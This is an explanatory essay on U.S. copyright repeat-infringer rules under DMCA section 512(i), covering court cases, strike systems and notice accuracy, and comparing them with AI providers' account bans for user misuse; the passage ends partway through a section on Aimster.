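# What Copyright's Repeat-Infringer Rules Teach About Banning AI Accounts for Misuse

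## What is a repeat-infringer rule, and how does it resemble an AI account ban?

A repeat-infringer policy is an online service's rule for terminating, in appropriate circumstances, the accounts of users who infringe copyright more than once. In the United States, these policies are based on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. The DMCA protects a service from damages for its users' infringement if the service meets certain conditions, including having such a policy. Lawyers call this protection a safe harbor. AI providers, the companies that give the public access to AI models, also close accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, ban users for misuse that ranges from scams to weapons development. Copyright has a much longer record, with nearly three decades of policies, lawsuits and studies about what happens when a service must threaten to remove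 its own customers.

### Why Congress created the safe harbors

Copyright gives the author of a song, film or book the exclusive right to copy and distribute it. Someone who does either without permission generally infringes. Under the statute (U.S. Copyright Office, *Chapter 5*), a court can award the copyright owner $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. A service with millions of users could owe a ruinous sum if a court held it responsible for everything they shared.

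The legal route to that result is secondary liability, or responsibility for someone else's wrong. Congress never put a standard for it in the Copyright Act, so judges developed their own. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes two forms in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Vicarious liability falls on a party that profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. The classic defendant is a dance hall owner whose band plays songs without a license. Contributory liability, as lower courts understood it in the 1990s, fell on a party that knew of the infringement and induced, caused or materially contributed to it.

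It was unclear how these doctrines applied to computer networks. *Section 512 of Title 17* (2020), the U.S. Copyright Office's study for Congress of how the safe harbors work, recounts the early cases. In *Playboy v. Frena* (1993), a subscriber uploaded Playboy's photographs to a computer bulletin board. The operator said he removed them as soon as he learned of them and watched for more, but the court held him directly liable because infringement requires no intent. In 1995, another court rejected claims of direct and vicarious liability against Netcom, an internet access provider, over a subscriber's postings, but let the contributory infringement claim go forward. That same year, a Clinton administration task force concluded that "the best policy is to hold the service provider liable."

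Internet companies told Congress that they could not run a business under that much uncertainty. Copyright owners feared that ordinary users would send near-perfect copies around the world. The compromise was the *Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, which became law on October 28, 1998. Congress left secondary liability to the courts and added section 512 to the copyright statute. A service that meets the section's conditions owes no money for its users' infringement, even if a court would otherwise find it liable. Courts can still issue narrow orders against it, including an order to terminate a named subscriber's account.

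### Conduits and hosts

Section 512 protects four functions, each with its own conditions: carrying traffic, temporary automatic storage, storing users' material, and linking. The two that matter most here are those of a conduit, which carries users' traffic as an internet access provider does, and a host, which stores what users upload as YouTube does. The same company can be both because the protection depends on the activity. In *Senate Report 105-190*, the Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example that providing the connection for a website is conduit activity, but hosting the website is not.

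To keep its protection, a conduit must transmit material automatically and at someone else's direction. It may not select the material, alter the content or keep copies longer than the transmission requires. It usually has nothing to take down. In *BMG Rights Management (US) LLC v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2018), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit noted that Cox, an internet provider with about 4.5 million subscribers, did not store infringing files on its servers and had no control over what subscribers kept on their own computers.

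A host can do more than a conduit, and Congress required more of it. A host must remove infringing material promptly once it knows of it or once a copyright owner sends a valid notice. It also may not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. A host can therefore remove the file as well as close the account, while closing the account is almost the only step a conduit can take.

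### How an infringement notice travels

An infringement notice is a copyright owner's formal complaint to a service that a user has infringed. Congress requires a notice to a host to be signed by the owner or an agent, identify the work, identify the allegedly infringing material well enough for the host to find it, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized. The sender must also state that the information is accurate, but only the statement that the sender is authorized to act for the owner is made under penalty of perjury. A sender who knowingly misrepresents that something infringes can owe damages to the people harmed.

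The host then removes the material and tells the user. A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice, swearing to that belief under penalty of perjury. The host forwards it to the copyright owner and must restore the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner first files a lawsuit. Congress provided no similar procedure for a user whose account the service has terminated.

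The notice process is different for a conduit. BMG, a music publisher, hired a firm called Rightscorp to monitor BitTorrent, a protocol that lets computers exchange pieces of files directly with one another. When Rightscorp saw someone sharing a client's song, it recorded the time and the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Rightscorp did not know who the person was, because only the internet provider could match the address to a customer, so it emailed the provider a notice and asked it to pass the notice on. The provider had not seen the sharing itself.

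A service may record each such notice as a strike, a violation that counts toward a heavier sanction. Cox had a thirteen-strike policy. It took no action on the first notice and sent warning emails for the second through seventh. It then imposed temporary restrictions and suspensions, and considered terminating the account only at the thirteenth notice.

### The wording of section 512(i)

The rule is a single clause, section 512(i)(1)(A), and all four safe harbors depend on it. Congress did not define any of the clause's six operative phrases.

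- The service must have "adopted" a policy. The U.S. Copyright Office treats this mostly as a question of fact, whether a policy exists at all. The clause does not require a written one, and an appeals court has accepted a policy whose details nobody had written down.
- It must have "reasonably implemented" the policy. Adoption concerns what a service undertakes to do, and implementation concerns what it does. Congress set no benchmark for reasonableness, which left the matter to the courts.
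- It "informs subscribers and account holders" of the policy. How much it must tell them is unclear. The Copyright Office objects that users who know only that a policy exists have to guess which conduct will cost them their account. The U.S. Senate committee read "subscribers" broadly enough to take in students on a university network, employees on an employer's, and members of a household who use one person's subscription.
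- The policy must provide for "termination." That means ending the account, a step beyond removing a file. The clause sets no period for the exclusion and imposes no express duty to stop the same person from opening a new account.
- Termination must follow "in appropriate circumstances." This is probably the loosest phrase of the six. The Copyright Office contrasts an educational message board, whose young users sometimes upload infringing material by accident, with a website built for distributing audio files. A strict two-strikes rule might suit the second and would be too harsh for the first.
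- The targets are "repeat infringers." The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit noted the missing definition and turned to ordinary meaning: someone who infringes a copyright more than once. That still leaves open what a service must know before it counts an infringement.

The repeat-infringer clause contains no number and no time window, though Congress was more exact elsewhere in section 512. A few lines after the clause, it defined "standard technical measures," the copyright-protection tools that services must also accommodate. Section 512(e) gives universities extra protection when their teachers and researchers infringe, but a university loses that protection if it has received more than two notices about the same person within three years. The Copyright Office thinks Congress intended to give services discretion over their repeat-infringer policies because services differ so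 much in size and purpose, but it also complains that some have used that discretion to adopt policies with very little deterrent effect.

### A threat, and a condition of protection

The Senate committee explained the rule in May 1998. It acknowledged that infringement ranges from inadvertent to willful and commercial, but wrote that people who "repeatedly or flagrantly" abuse their internet access at the expense of others' intellectual property "should know that there is a realistic threat of losing that access." The House Commerce Committee used the same words in its report. The purpose was deterrence, and the committees went slightly further than the enacted text, which mentions only repeat infringers.

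In the same passage, the Senate committee said it did not mean to make providers investigate possible infringements, monitor their services, or make difficult judgments about what infringes. Section 512(m) turned part of this into law by letting a service keep its safe harbor without looking for infringement. A service therefore has to credibly threaten infringers even though it has no duty to find out who they are. In practice, it relies on copyright owners' accusations.

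Section 512(i) also does not require any service to terminate anyone. The safe harbors apply "only if" a service has a policy for terminating repeat infringers, so a service without one loses the protection but does not become liable for that reason. Under section 512(l), a court cannot hold the lost protection against the service's other defenses, and the copyright owner still has to prove secondary liability in the usual way. The Congressional Research Service therefore describes the conditions as optional. The pressure on a service to comply depends on what it would risk without the safe harbor. The Supreme Court reduced that risk in March 2026 when it ruled for Cox in a later case.

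### How an AI account ban compares

An AI account ban is a provider's termination of an account's access, rather than a warning, a temporary suspension or a refusal to answer a particular request. The provider acts under its terms of service and its usage policy, which sets out what people may use its models for. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists grounds for a ban, including repeated violations of its usage policy, account creation from an unsupported location, and breaches of its terms of service. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists sanctions from warnings to termination, and says the company considers the severity of a violation and the user's past violations, among other factors. According to OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*, further violations after a warning can lead to permanent deactivation. No equivalent of section 512 protects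 a provider from liability in return for taking these measures.

| | Termination under a repeat-infringer policy | AI account ban |
|---|---|---|
| Who detects the conduct | Usually the copyright owner or a firm it hires | Usually the provider, with automated tools and its own investigators |
| Who alleges it | The copyright owner, in an infringement notice | The provider, sometimes after an outside report |
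| What harm is at stake | The owner's lost income and control over a work | Harm to the public or to users, from fraud to weapons |
| What the user loses | From a conduit, internet access, perhaps for a whole household; from a host, an account on one service | Access to one provider's models |
| Who reviews the decision | The service, if it chooses to; the statutory counter-notice covers only removed material | The provider's own staff, on appeal |

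The largest difference is that an AI provider can examine the activity on its own systems, whereas Cox had only an IP address and an outside party's accusation. Anthropic's transparency page describes a Safeguards Team that builds detection and monitoring to enforce the usage policy. OpenAI searches for accounts that people could use to defraud others, and also accepts outside reports. Seeing the activity directly should give providers better evidence, but it also means that one company gathers the evidence, makes the accusation and decides the appeal.

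The harms from copyright infringement and AI misuse differ in kind as well as in size. The copyright statute sets damages per work infringed, and waiting for a second offense does the owner comparatively little harm. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit developing weapons, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, and a single success with one of these could be catastrophic. Repetition alone would be a poor trigger for a ban in such cases, which is presumably why OpenAI also weighs severity.

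In a 2020 letter to two senators, covered by the file-sharing news site TorrentFreak in *U.S. Copyright Office*, the U.S. Copyright Office argued that losing the only local broadband provider is likely to hurt a user more than losing a social media account with ready substitutes. It suggested that Congress consider milder penalties, such as slower service, for some users of conduit services such as broadband. An AI account is closer to the social media account, at least while rival models are easy to get, so a mistaken ban probably harms most users less than a mistaken disconnection. Rival models also make it easier for a banned user to carry on elsewhere.

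Three questions from the copyright record also apply to AI account bans. The first, proof, is how much evidence a service needs before it counts a violation, and whether it can tie that violation to a person when several people share an account. The second, return, is whether termination keeps anyone out, since a removed user may open another account or borrow someone else's. The third, deterrence, is whether the "realistic threat" of losing access the committees wanted changes what users do.

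## Who counted as a repeat infringer, and on what proof?

Congress did not define "infringer" in section 512(i), so a service must decide who counts as one before it can terminate repeat infringers. The word could mean someone a court has found liable, someone who has in fact infringed, or someone a copyright owner has accused. The choice matters because accusations are far more common than judgments. Rightscorp alone sent Cox millions of notices, while a judgment against a single user can take years.

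### The case for each meaning

Because Congress wrote of "alleged" infringers and "claimed" infringement elsewhere in the DMCA, Cox argued that "infringer" on its own must mean someone whose infringement a court has confirmed. Fairness also supports this reading, since a court hears the user's side, including defenses such as fair use, which permits some copying for purposes like criticism. *Reinterpreting Repeat Infringement in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, a 2023 law review article by McGhee, reports that the copyright scholar David Nimmer thought this reading would also settle how many infringements are too many, since a service would count court orders. But as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit pointed out, Nimmer's treatise also covers a user whom the service actually knows to have infringed, even without a court judgment.

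Copyright owners reply that hardly anyone would ever qualify as a repeat infringer. *Repeat Infringement in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (Sawicki 2006), a student comment in the University of Chicago Law Review, adds that cases that go to trial tend to raise difficult copyright questions, which Congress did not want services to act on. Owners with enough at stake to pursue a trial also need the service's help least.

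The second meaning, actual infringement, is closest to ordinary English. Under section 501(a) of the copyright statute, anyone who violates a copyright owner's exclusive rights is an infringer, whether or not anyone sues. This meaning is hard to apply because a service that receives a complaint usually cannot establish what happened, who owned the work, or whether the user had permission.

Counting accusations avoids that difficulty, because a service can always count the notices it receives. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 Report*, its 2020 study for Congress, adopts this third meaning and reads the term as "repeat alleged infringer." The Office argues that Congress built a fast system that works outside the courts, and that requiring several lawsuits per user would defeat it. It also doubts that losing an account would deter people who had already risked court-ordered damages.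 During the study, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, had argued against this reading because Congress wrote "repeat infringer," not "repeat alleged infringer." CTIA, which represents wireless companies, had objected that the accusers are interested parties.

### MP3tunes and the users who did not know

The Second Circuit's *EMI Christian Music Group, Inc. v. MP3tunes, LLC* (2016) was the first appeals court ruling to define "repeat infringer." MP3tunes ran an online "locker" where people stored music. A companion website, sideload.com, let them search the internet for free music files and copy, or "sideload," them straight into their lockers. Many of the files were allegedly pirated, and the record company EMI sued in 2007.

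MP3tunes had closed 153 accounts whose owners let other people copy music from their lockers. The trial judge considered that enough, according to Colella's article for the law firm Morrison & Foerster. He counted as repeat infringers only users who knowingly put infringing material on the internet for others, not people who copied songs for their own enjoyment and were "oblivious to the copyrights of others."

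The Second Circuit rejected both limits. Copyright infringement requires no unlawful intent, and a person can infringe by downloading as well as by uploading. Someone who repeatedly copies protected songs for personal use is therefore a repeat infringer, even without knowing the copying is illegal. The court's definition also did not require a court judgment, though the dispute was about users' knowledge.

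The ruling also changed what a service had to do with its notices. When EMI complained about a link, MP3tunes removed it but did not check which users had created the link or copied the file, and the court thought it should have. MP3tunes objected that Congress had excused services from monitoring, but the judges answered that the company already had the notices and the user records and only had to match them. WILMap's *EMI v. MP3Tunes*, a Stanford summary of the case, quotes a passage saying that a jury could treat the failure to track these users as evidence of willful blindness, a deliberate effort not to find out.

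This means that if fifty people had copied a file, one complaint about one link could produce fifty strikes. Dropbox, Facebook, Google, Pinterest and Twitter supported a request for a rehearing and warned that services would have to penalize people for merely viewing something that a copyright owner later complained about. The court denied the request. The companies' concern about fairness was reasonable, since such a user may never have received a warning. But MP3tunes had not tried to match notices to users, so the case did not test how a careful service should treat someone who copied a file before the complaint arrived.

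### BMG v. Cox and the missing court judgment

Two years later, Cox argued to the Fourth Circuit that it had complied with section 512(i) because BMG could not identify any subscriber whom a court had repeatedly found liable and whose account Cox had failed to terminate.

The court agreed with Cox that "infringer" and "alleged infringer" must mean different things, but not that the difference depends on a court judgment. Someone who actually infringed already differs from someone who has only been accused, because an allegation "could be false."

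The judges also relied on section 512(g), which protects a host from liability for removing material by mistake. That section distinguishes between activity that is claimed to be infringing, activity that appears infringing from the facts, and activity "ultimately determined to be infringing." Congress evidently knew how to refer to a court's decision, but it did not do so in the repeat-infringer clause. The court also returned to the "realistic threat" that the congressional committees had described. It reasoned that the threat of losing internet access would hardly deter anyone if it applied only to people who had already lost several lawsuits. Finally, it noted that Cox's own policy was based on complaints rather than judgments, so the policy would not have met the standard Cox was arguing for.

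The court rejected the first meaning and settled on actual infringement, but it left open how a service should recognize infringement. Later writers have sometimes read more into the decision. McGhee, for example, describes it as holding that the term covers alleged infringers. Cox argued that it lacked actual knowledge of its subscribers' infringement. The court replied that Cox had reactivated terminated customers regardless of what it knew about them, and that a service claiming the safe harbor has to prove it qualifies. Because Cox's conduct was so poor, the court never had to say how reliable a notice must be before it counts.

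After *Cox*, a cautious service would count every notice as an infringement. It could lose the safe harbor if it ignores a correct notice, whereas believing a false one mainly harms the user.

### When a notice is defective

Some complaints don't meet the statutory requirements for a notice, for example because they lack a signature or the sworn statement of authority. The Senate committee said in 1998 that a court may not use such a complaint as proof that the service knew about the infringement.

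The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, took a similar approach in *CCBill*. The U.S. Copyright Office reports that, under the court's test, a service implements a repeat-infringer policy if it has a working system for receiving notices, has a procedure for dealing with notices that comply with the DMCA, and does not actively prevent copyright owners from collecting the information they need to send notices. The second requirement does not oblige a service to have a procedure for counting unsworn complaints, because they do not comply with the DMCA.

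The sender swears only to having authority, so the requirement helps protect users against impostors but does little about an authorized sender who is wrong about the infringement. A service can also abuse the rule. Escape Media, which Capitol Records sued, had a procedure it called "DMCA Lite" for notices it considered defective, and over two years it put more than 90 percent of the notices it received in that category. The court concluded that the company was not applying the procedure sincerely.

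### From notices to strikes

Most services turned these legal questions into a counting rule. The early rules varied widely and together reflected all three meanings of "infringer." Sawicki quotes several from 2006. The internet provider NetZero closed an account only after an owner sent a notice and a court order or the subscriber's own admission later confirmed it. EarthLink reserved the right to terminate anyone who infringed and gave no standard of proof. Verizon Online's grounds for termination included two court findings of infringement, a broken settlement agreement, and a valid notice that the subscriber had not contested.

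A service must also decide whether to count notices, works, or files, since one notice can list many works. The video host Veoh counted notices. It terminated users only after a second notice, even if the first listed several infringements, and a federal trial court in California accepted this. The court also let Veoh ignore matches from its own copyright filter and count only what owners reported. AI providers rely heavily on similar internal flags, so the *Veoh* approach would leave them with little to count.

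Under YouTube's current system, a copyright owner first asks the company to remove a video. According to YouTube's *Tips for copyright removals*, staff or systems review the request, and if it appears valid, YouTube removes the video and issues a strike. The company does not decide who owns the work. *Copyright strike basics* says that a video can carry only one strike at a time and that a channel with three is subject to termination, along with any associated channels. If YouTube terminates the channel, the user loses all uploaded videos and may not create new channels.

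A strike expires after 90 days, but only if the user completes Copyright School, which consists of four multiple-choice questions. The user can also try to clear the strike by persuading the owner to retract the complaint or by sending a counter-notice. Deleting the video does not clear the strike. However, according to YouTube's *Understand copyright strikes*, if the owner schedules the removal in advance, the user has seven days to delete the video and avoid the strike. Members of YouTube's partner program, which lets creators earn money from their videos, get seven extra days after a third strike to contest it before they lose the channel.

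YouTube keeps these strikes separate from Content ID, its automated system for finding copies of protected works. A Content ID match normally produces no strike, but if the user disputes the match without a valid reason, the copyright owner can file a formal removal request, which can lead to one.

The website Motherless was at the other extreme. Its operator had no fixed threshold and judged each user individually. The Ninth Circuit allowed him to consider how many complaints a user had attracted, how much infringing material those complaints involved, and whether the user seemed to have acted maliciously or intentionally.

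| Service | What counts as a strike | How many lead to termination | When strikes expire | What discretion remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (2026) | An apparently valid removal request, with one strike per video at a time | Three active strikes | After 90 days, if the user completes Copyright School | YouTube reviews requests, and a third strike makes a channel "subject to" termination |
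| Veoh | An owner's notice, however many works it lists | Two | Not specified | Veoh could ignore its own filter's matches |
| Motherless | No fixed unit | No fixed number | Not specified | The operator weighed quantity and apparent intent |
| Cox | An owner's notice, at most one per subscriber per day | Thirteen, for consideration only | The count restarted every six months | Termination was never automatic |
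| Verizon Online (2006) | A court finding, a broken settlement, an uncontested notice or flagrant abuse | Two court findings, or possibly one uncontested notice | Not specified | Verizon said only that these circumstances "may" justify termination |

### The same five notices under different rules

A hypothetical example shows how much the counting rule matters. Suppose that five of a user's videos attract complaints, that nobody sues, and that the user contests nothing:

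- On January 5, an owner sends a notice about one video that contains three protected songs.
- Later that day, a different owner sends a notice about a second video.
- On February 20, the service receives a complaint about a third video, but the sworn statement is missing.
- On April 20, it receives a valid notice about a fourth video.
- On April 21, it receives a valid notice about a fifth.

| Counting rule | What the service counts | Outcome |
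|---|---|---|
| Court judgments only | Nothing | The account stays open |
| Three infringed works | The three songs in the first notice | The service closes the account on January 5, after one notice |
| Two notices, as at Veoh | The two notices from January 5 | The service closes the account on January 5, after the second notice |
| Three complaints of any quality, with no expiry | The first three complaints | The service closes the account on February 20, because of the defective complaint |
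| YouTube's rule, if the user completed Copyright School in January | The January strikes expire on April 5, leaving the two from April | The account stays open |
| YouTube's rule, if the user never completed it | The January strikes are still active on April 20, so the fourth notice brings the third strike | The account is subject to termination on April 20 |
| Cox's rule | At most four notices, since the two from January 5 count once | The user receives warning emails |

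The user's conduct and the owners' evidence are the same in every row. On YouTube, a four-question quiz determines whether the user keeps the account or might lose it. That may be defensible if the purpose is to teach people about copyright, since the quiz at least ensures that the user has seen the rules, but it does little to identify the worse infringer.

### How often notices are wrong

All of these rules except the first depend on the accuracy of complaints. The best-known study is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, published in 2016 and updated in 2017. It used surveys, interviews and public data, and covered at least 29 services by McGhee's count. It found a "high number of questionable notices" and that users almost never send counter-notices.

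A notice can be questionable without being false. It may identify the work badly, or concern a use that a court might or might not consider fair. The number of counter-notices is also a poor estimate of the number of mistakes. Counter-notices could be rare because most complaints are correct, or because sending one requires a sworn statement and risks a lawsuit, which may deter someone who has only lost a home video.

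George Ford published a critique of the study, and the U.S. Copyright Office was cautious about all the research it received. Notices pass privately between companies, so outsiders see only part of the system. Google sends copies of many notices to Lumen, a public database, but copyright owners' actions through YouTube's Content ID do not seem to appear there. The Office concluded that many of the problems people had described to it were difficult to quantify. This applies to owners' complaints about piracy as much as to users' complaints about errors.

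More recently, YouTube has said that each year it terminates tens of thousands of accounts that try to abuse its copyright tools. This shows that deliberate misuse is common enough to need routine enforcement. The figure does not give an error rate, because it does not count honest mistakes and YouTube does not say in the same place how many requests it receives.

Requiring several strikes is partly a way to cope with errors. Suppose, for illustration, that one notice in ten is wrong and that errors are independent of each other. If a service terminates a user after two notices, the chance that both are correct is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, so in 19 percent of cases it would terminate someone without two real infringements. If it waits for three notices, the chance that fewer than two are correct falls to 2.8 percent.

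But errors are often not independent. A monitoring firm that mistakes a licensed recording for a pirated one will probably make the same mistake every time, and a copyright owner with a grudge against a user can send ten false notices as easily as one. In these cases, a higher threshold only delays the wrong decision, and the service has to examine at least one notice properly.

### A subscription is not a person

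Conduits have an additional problem, because even a correct notice may not identify the infringer. The provider can match an IP address to an account holder, but a family, several roommates or a café's customers can all share one connection.

The official caption of BMG's lawsuit identifies one defendant, "John Doe," only as the subscriber at a particular IP address.

The gap makes repeat infringement especially hard to prove. Suppose a provider receives five accurate notices about one address. One person may have infringed five times, or five people may have infringed once each, in which case no one in the household is a repeat infringer. The provider cannot tell which happened from more notices of the same kind. The Senate committee read "subscribers" broadly enough to include family members who do not pay the bill, but the provider can usually act only on the whole account, so a parent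 may lose internet access because of a teenager's infringement.

A provider can sometimes learn who infringed by talking to the subscriber. Cox's suspensions eventually required subscribers to speak to a technician, and its records describe one customer who was upset at getting caught "after years of doing this." Such an admission is much better proof than another notice because it connects a person to the conduct. A host has less difficulty because it knows which account uploaded the file, although it may not know who was using that account.

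### Proposals for a better rule

The U.S. Copyright Office's main complaints in 2020 were that services had so much freedom to define "repeat infringer" that copyright owners could not predict who would qualify, and that some courts had accepted unwritten policies. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *US Copyright Office Issues Long Awaited Report on the DMCA Safe Harbors*, the Office suggested that Congress might clarify whether the term covers alleged infringers and require, at a minimum, a clear, documented and public policy.

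McGhee supports publishing the policies but strongly objects to treating a notice as a proven strike, comparing this to counting a lawsuit as won when it is filed. The comparison is fair, but the service still needs a better basis for counting strikes.

Sawicki would count a strike only when the owner and the service both accept that the user infringed, and two such findings could lead to termination. He prefers counting findings to counting infringed works, so that a user receives a warning between the first and the second. To stop services from refusing every claim, courts would withhold the safe harbor from a service that rejected convincing, uncontradicted evidence. He would also spare people who use protected material in new creative work, such as a musician who samples a song, because they rarely take sales from the original. The main targets would be people who distribute complete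 copies, and he leaves open whether people who only download should count.

This plan's weakness is that the user is not a party to the agreement. Sawicki expects services to defend their customers in order to compete for them, but competition offers little protection where people have only one broadband provider. He also assumes that copyright owners usually notice only heavy infringers, so two findings imply many more than two infringements. Automated monitoring makes that assumption harder to defend.

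McGhee would instead vary the penalty with the user's intent, whether the infringement was commercial, and the size of the service. A large platform would terminate a willful commercial infringer's account after two strikes, but it would first suspend an inadvertent noncommercial infringer and terminate the account only at the seventh strike. Smaller platforms would mostly allow one more strike. A service would presume that a user's first commercial infringement was unintentional, warn the user, and treat later ones as willful.

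This fits Congress's remark that infringement ranges from inadvertent to willful and commercial. But if the first notice was wrong, the user may enter the harshest category without having infringed. McGhee also suggests that copyright owners could select the type of infringer when they file a complaint, which would let the accuser influence the penalty.

Civil-liberties and user groups make the more basic objection that people can lose their ability to speak or get online because of a private accusation. Authors Alliance (2020), summarizing the Copyright Office's study, reports their view that the system protects users poorly when someone wrongly targets their work. McGhee repeats an example in which a political candidate files a copyright complaint against a critical video two weeks before an election. Even if the critic sends a counter-notice at once, the video could stay offline until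 after the vote. If the complaint also counts as a strike, the critic moves closer to losing the account.

Copyright owners can fairly object that requiring proof in court would protect almost every infringer as well as innocent users. As a compromise, a service could treat a notice as evidence, tell the user about the allegation, and consider any reply before recording a strike. This would cost more than counting notices, and Congress did not require it.

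## Which enforcement did courts accept as reasonable, and which did they reject?

After deciding what counts as a strike, a service must still act on the strikes it records. Congress did not define what it means to have "reasonably implemented" a repeat-infringer policy, so judges have decided case by case, usually after a copyright owner sued and the service claimed the safe harbor as a defense.

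### The test in *CCBill*

Later courts have used the test from the Ninth Circuit's *Perfect 10, Inc. v. CCBill LLC* (2007). Perfect 10, which published an adult magazine and website, complained that other websites had copied its pictures. It sued CWIE, which hosted those sites, and CCBill, a related company that processed their customers' payments.

To implement a repeat-infringer policy, a service must have a working notice system and a procedure for handling valid notices, and it must not obstruct copyright owners who want to send notices. The implementation is reasonable if the service terminates, in appropriate circumstances, users who "repeatedly or blatantly" infringe.

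Most of this is about office procedure. The court did not set a number of strikes, a deadline, or a share of infringers that a service must catch. It also did not explain "blatantly," a word that goes beyond the statute's reference to repetition and might cover a single flagrant case.

The judges applied the test leniently. Perfect 10 had found a page in the companies' log of notices where the names of website operators were left blank. The rest of the log usually included a name or an email address, and the court considered that adequate. It also held that a service need not search for repeat infringers. CWIE hosted sites with "illegal" and "stolen" in their names, but the judges thought the words might be an attempt to make the pictures more titillating rather than an admission that they were illegal or stolen.

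Courts were stricter with Perfect 10, which sent 22,185 pages of pictures in October 2002, an accompanying spreadsheet in July 2003, and sworn statements that December. The court refused to let it combine several defective notices into one valid notice, partly because of the work this would create for the service. The court also noted that an accusation can lead to a user's lawful speech being removed or their account being closed.

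The Ninth Circuit sent the companies' case back because the trial judge had ignored notices from other copyright owners. Those notices mattered because Congress made the safe harbor depend on the service's policy, not on its treatment of one complainant. A service that handles one owner's notices perfectly can therefore lose its protection against that owner if it neglects other owners' notices.

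### One operator's judgment

In *Ventura Content v. Motherless* (2018), the Ninth Circuit considered how informal a repeat-infringer policy can be. Motherless hosted more than 12.6 million pictures and videos, most of them pornographic, and had nearly 750,000 active users in 2011. Its owner, Joshua Lange, was the only employee. He and a contractor screened uploads by looking at thumbnails, and Lange viewed about 80 a minute.

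Ventura, a producer of pornographic films, found 33 clips from its films on the site. It sued in 2011 without ever sending a notice. Lange had to ask twice for the clips' web addresses, and he deleted the clips the day he received the addresses.

Motherless needed a repeat-infringer policy as well as prompt removal. Lange had announced on the site that he terminated repeat infringers "when appropriate," but he had never written down the details. He testified that he considered the number of complaints, the amount of material they covered, the time between notices, the user's apparent intent, the account's age, the total amount of material it held, and whether the notices complied with the DMCA.

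He usually left an account open after one notice and closed it after two. If a single notice listed many files, he might make a "gut decision" to close the account at once. He saved the notices and could look up how often he had deleted a user's files, and why. But he kept no list of the users whose files had been reported in notices.

Two of the three judges accepted Lange's policy even though its details were not in writing. They reasoned that Congress requires a service to tell users that it has a policy, but does not require it to write down the details. A larger company might need written instructions for its staff, but Lange made every termination decision himself.

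The results seem to have persuaded the judges most. Between 2008 and 2011, Lange closed more than 33,000 accounts for violations of all kinds. He estimated that 4 to 6 percent of these involved copyright, which would be 1,320 to 1,980 users. Ventura could name only nine alleged repeat infringers whom Lange had missed. Six of those cases came before the lawsuit, and only four of the six users had received more than one notice. The court calculated that Lange had missed fewer than one repeat infringer per 100,000 active users. The judges admitted that his "unsystematic and casual implementation" left room for doubt, but wrote that "doubt is not evidence" and that the safe harbor does not require perfection.

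The court's comparison with active users is too favorable to Lange, since most of them had presumably never infringed. It is better to compare the four misses with the terminations, which gives a rate of 0.2 to 0.3 percent, still very low. The count of four is less reliable, because Ventura could find only the misses that had left a trace in the site's own records. A count of banned AI accounts would likewise leave out the people the provider never noticed.

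The opinion also collects factors from earlier cases. The factors in a service's favor were keeping a log of notices, blocking an infringer's name and email address from further uploads, putting terminated users' addresses on a banned list, and stopping those users from reopening their accounts. The factors against a service were changing the address for notices without telling anyone, taking part in the infringement, letting terminated users rejoin, and refusing to terminate known repeat infringers.

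Few of the favorable factors applied to Lange. He kept no log of users and, according to law professor Eric Goldman's blog post *Bittersweet DMCA Safe Harbor Defense Win in Ninth Circuit*, had no automated way to stop terminated members from rejoining. Goldman welcomed the flexibility but was not sure that a site with more than one decision-maker could get the same result.

### Judge Rawlinson's dissent

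Judge Johnnie Rawlinson would have sent the case to trial. Lange had won on summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that is allowed only when the parties don't genuinely dispute any important fact. The judge must also interpret the evidence in favor of the side opposing the ruling, here Ventura. Rawlinson saw a "gargantuan issue of fact" about whether Motherless had a policy at all.

She pointed out that Lange had described his policy in several ways. He said once that he had a written policy of closing an account after more than one notice, and another time he described an automated system, which he later admitted did not exist. The majority took the policy to be his personal judgment. If his rule was two notices, he had broken it for one of the site's biggest uploaders, known as Kristy7187, who kept an account until the fourth valid notice.

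Rawlinson's best argument is that the majority relied on how few missed infringers Ventura had proved, even though Lange's records were too poor to reveal most of them. She called the evidence "garbage in, garbage out." Lange also had no way to identify repeat infringers among people who uploaded files anonymously.

The majority replied that members had supplied 85 percent of the uploads and that none of Ventura's clips came from anonymous users. This answer is weak because the other 15 percent could be nearly two million files on a site of that size, and under *CCBill* it should not matter much whose work the anonymous users copied. The majority could have pointed out instead that section 512(i) covers only "subscribers and account holders," and an anonymous uploader has no account to close.

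That would still leave the members Lange overlooked. Rawlinson seems right that a jury should have decided whether to believe Lange's account of them, even if it would probably have ruled for him.

### Complaints that nobody could act on

Neither of the next two services lost because its policy was too lenient. Each had arranged things so that complaints could have little effect.

In the spring of 2000, Stephen Robertson scanned stories by the science fiction writer Harlan Ellison and posted them on Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups. Copies reached the servers of AOL, then a very large internet provider. Ellison's lawyer emailed AOL a notice, which AOL said it never received.

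In *Ellison v. Robertson* (2004), the Ninth Circuit recounted that AOL changed its address for complaints in the fall of 1999 but didn't register the new one with the U.S. Copyright Office until April 2000. In the meantime, AOL neither forwarded messages from the old address nor told senders that nobody was reading them. The court said AOL had let notices "fall into a vacuum." Because a reasonable jury could find that AOL had not implemented its policy, the court left a jury to decide whether AOL qualified for the safe harbor.

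A service that waits for owners to report infringement has no other source of strikes, so for several months AOL's policy could hardly have worked for owners who used the old address. That makes the court's response to a clerical mistake seem less harsh, even though AOL had registered the correct address before Ellison's lawyer wrote.

Aimster let people swap files through instant messaging and encrypted every transfer, so it could not see what its users were copying. It had a repeat-infringer policy, but the trial judge held that a service does not implement a policy by adopting it and then "purposely eviscerating any hope" of carrying it out.

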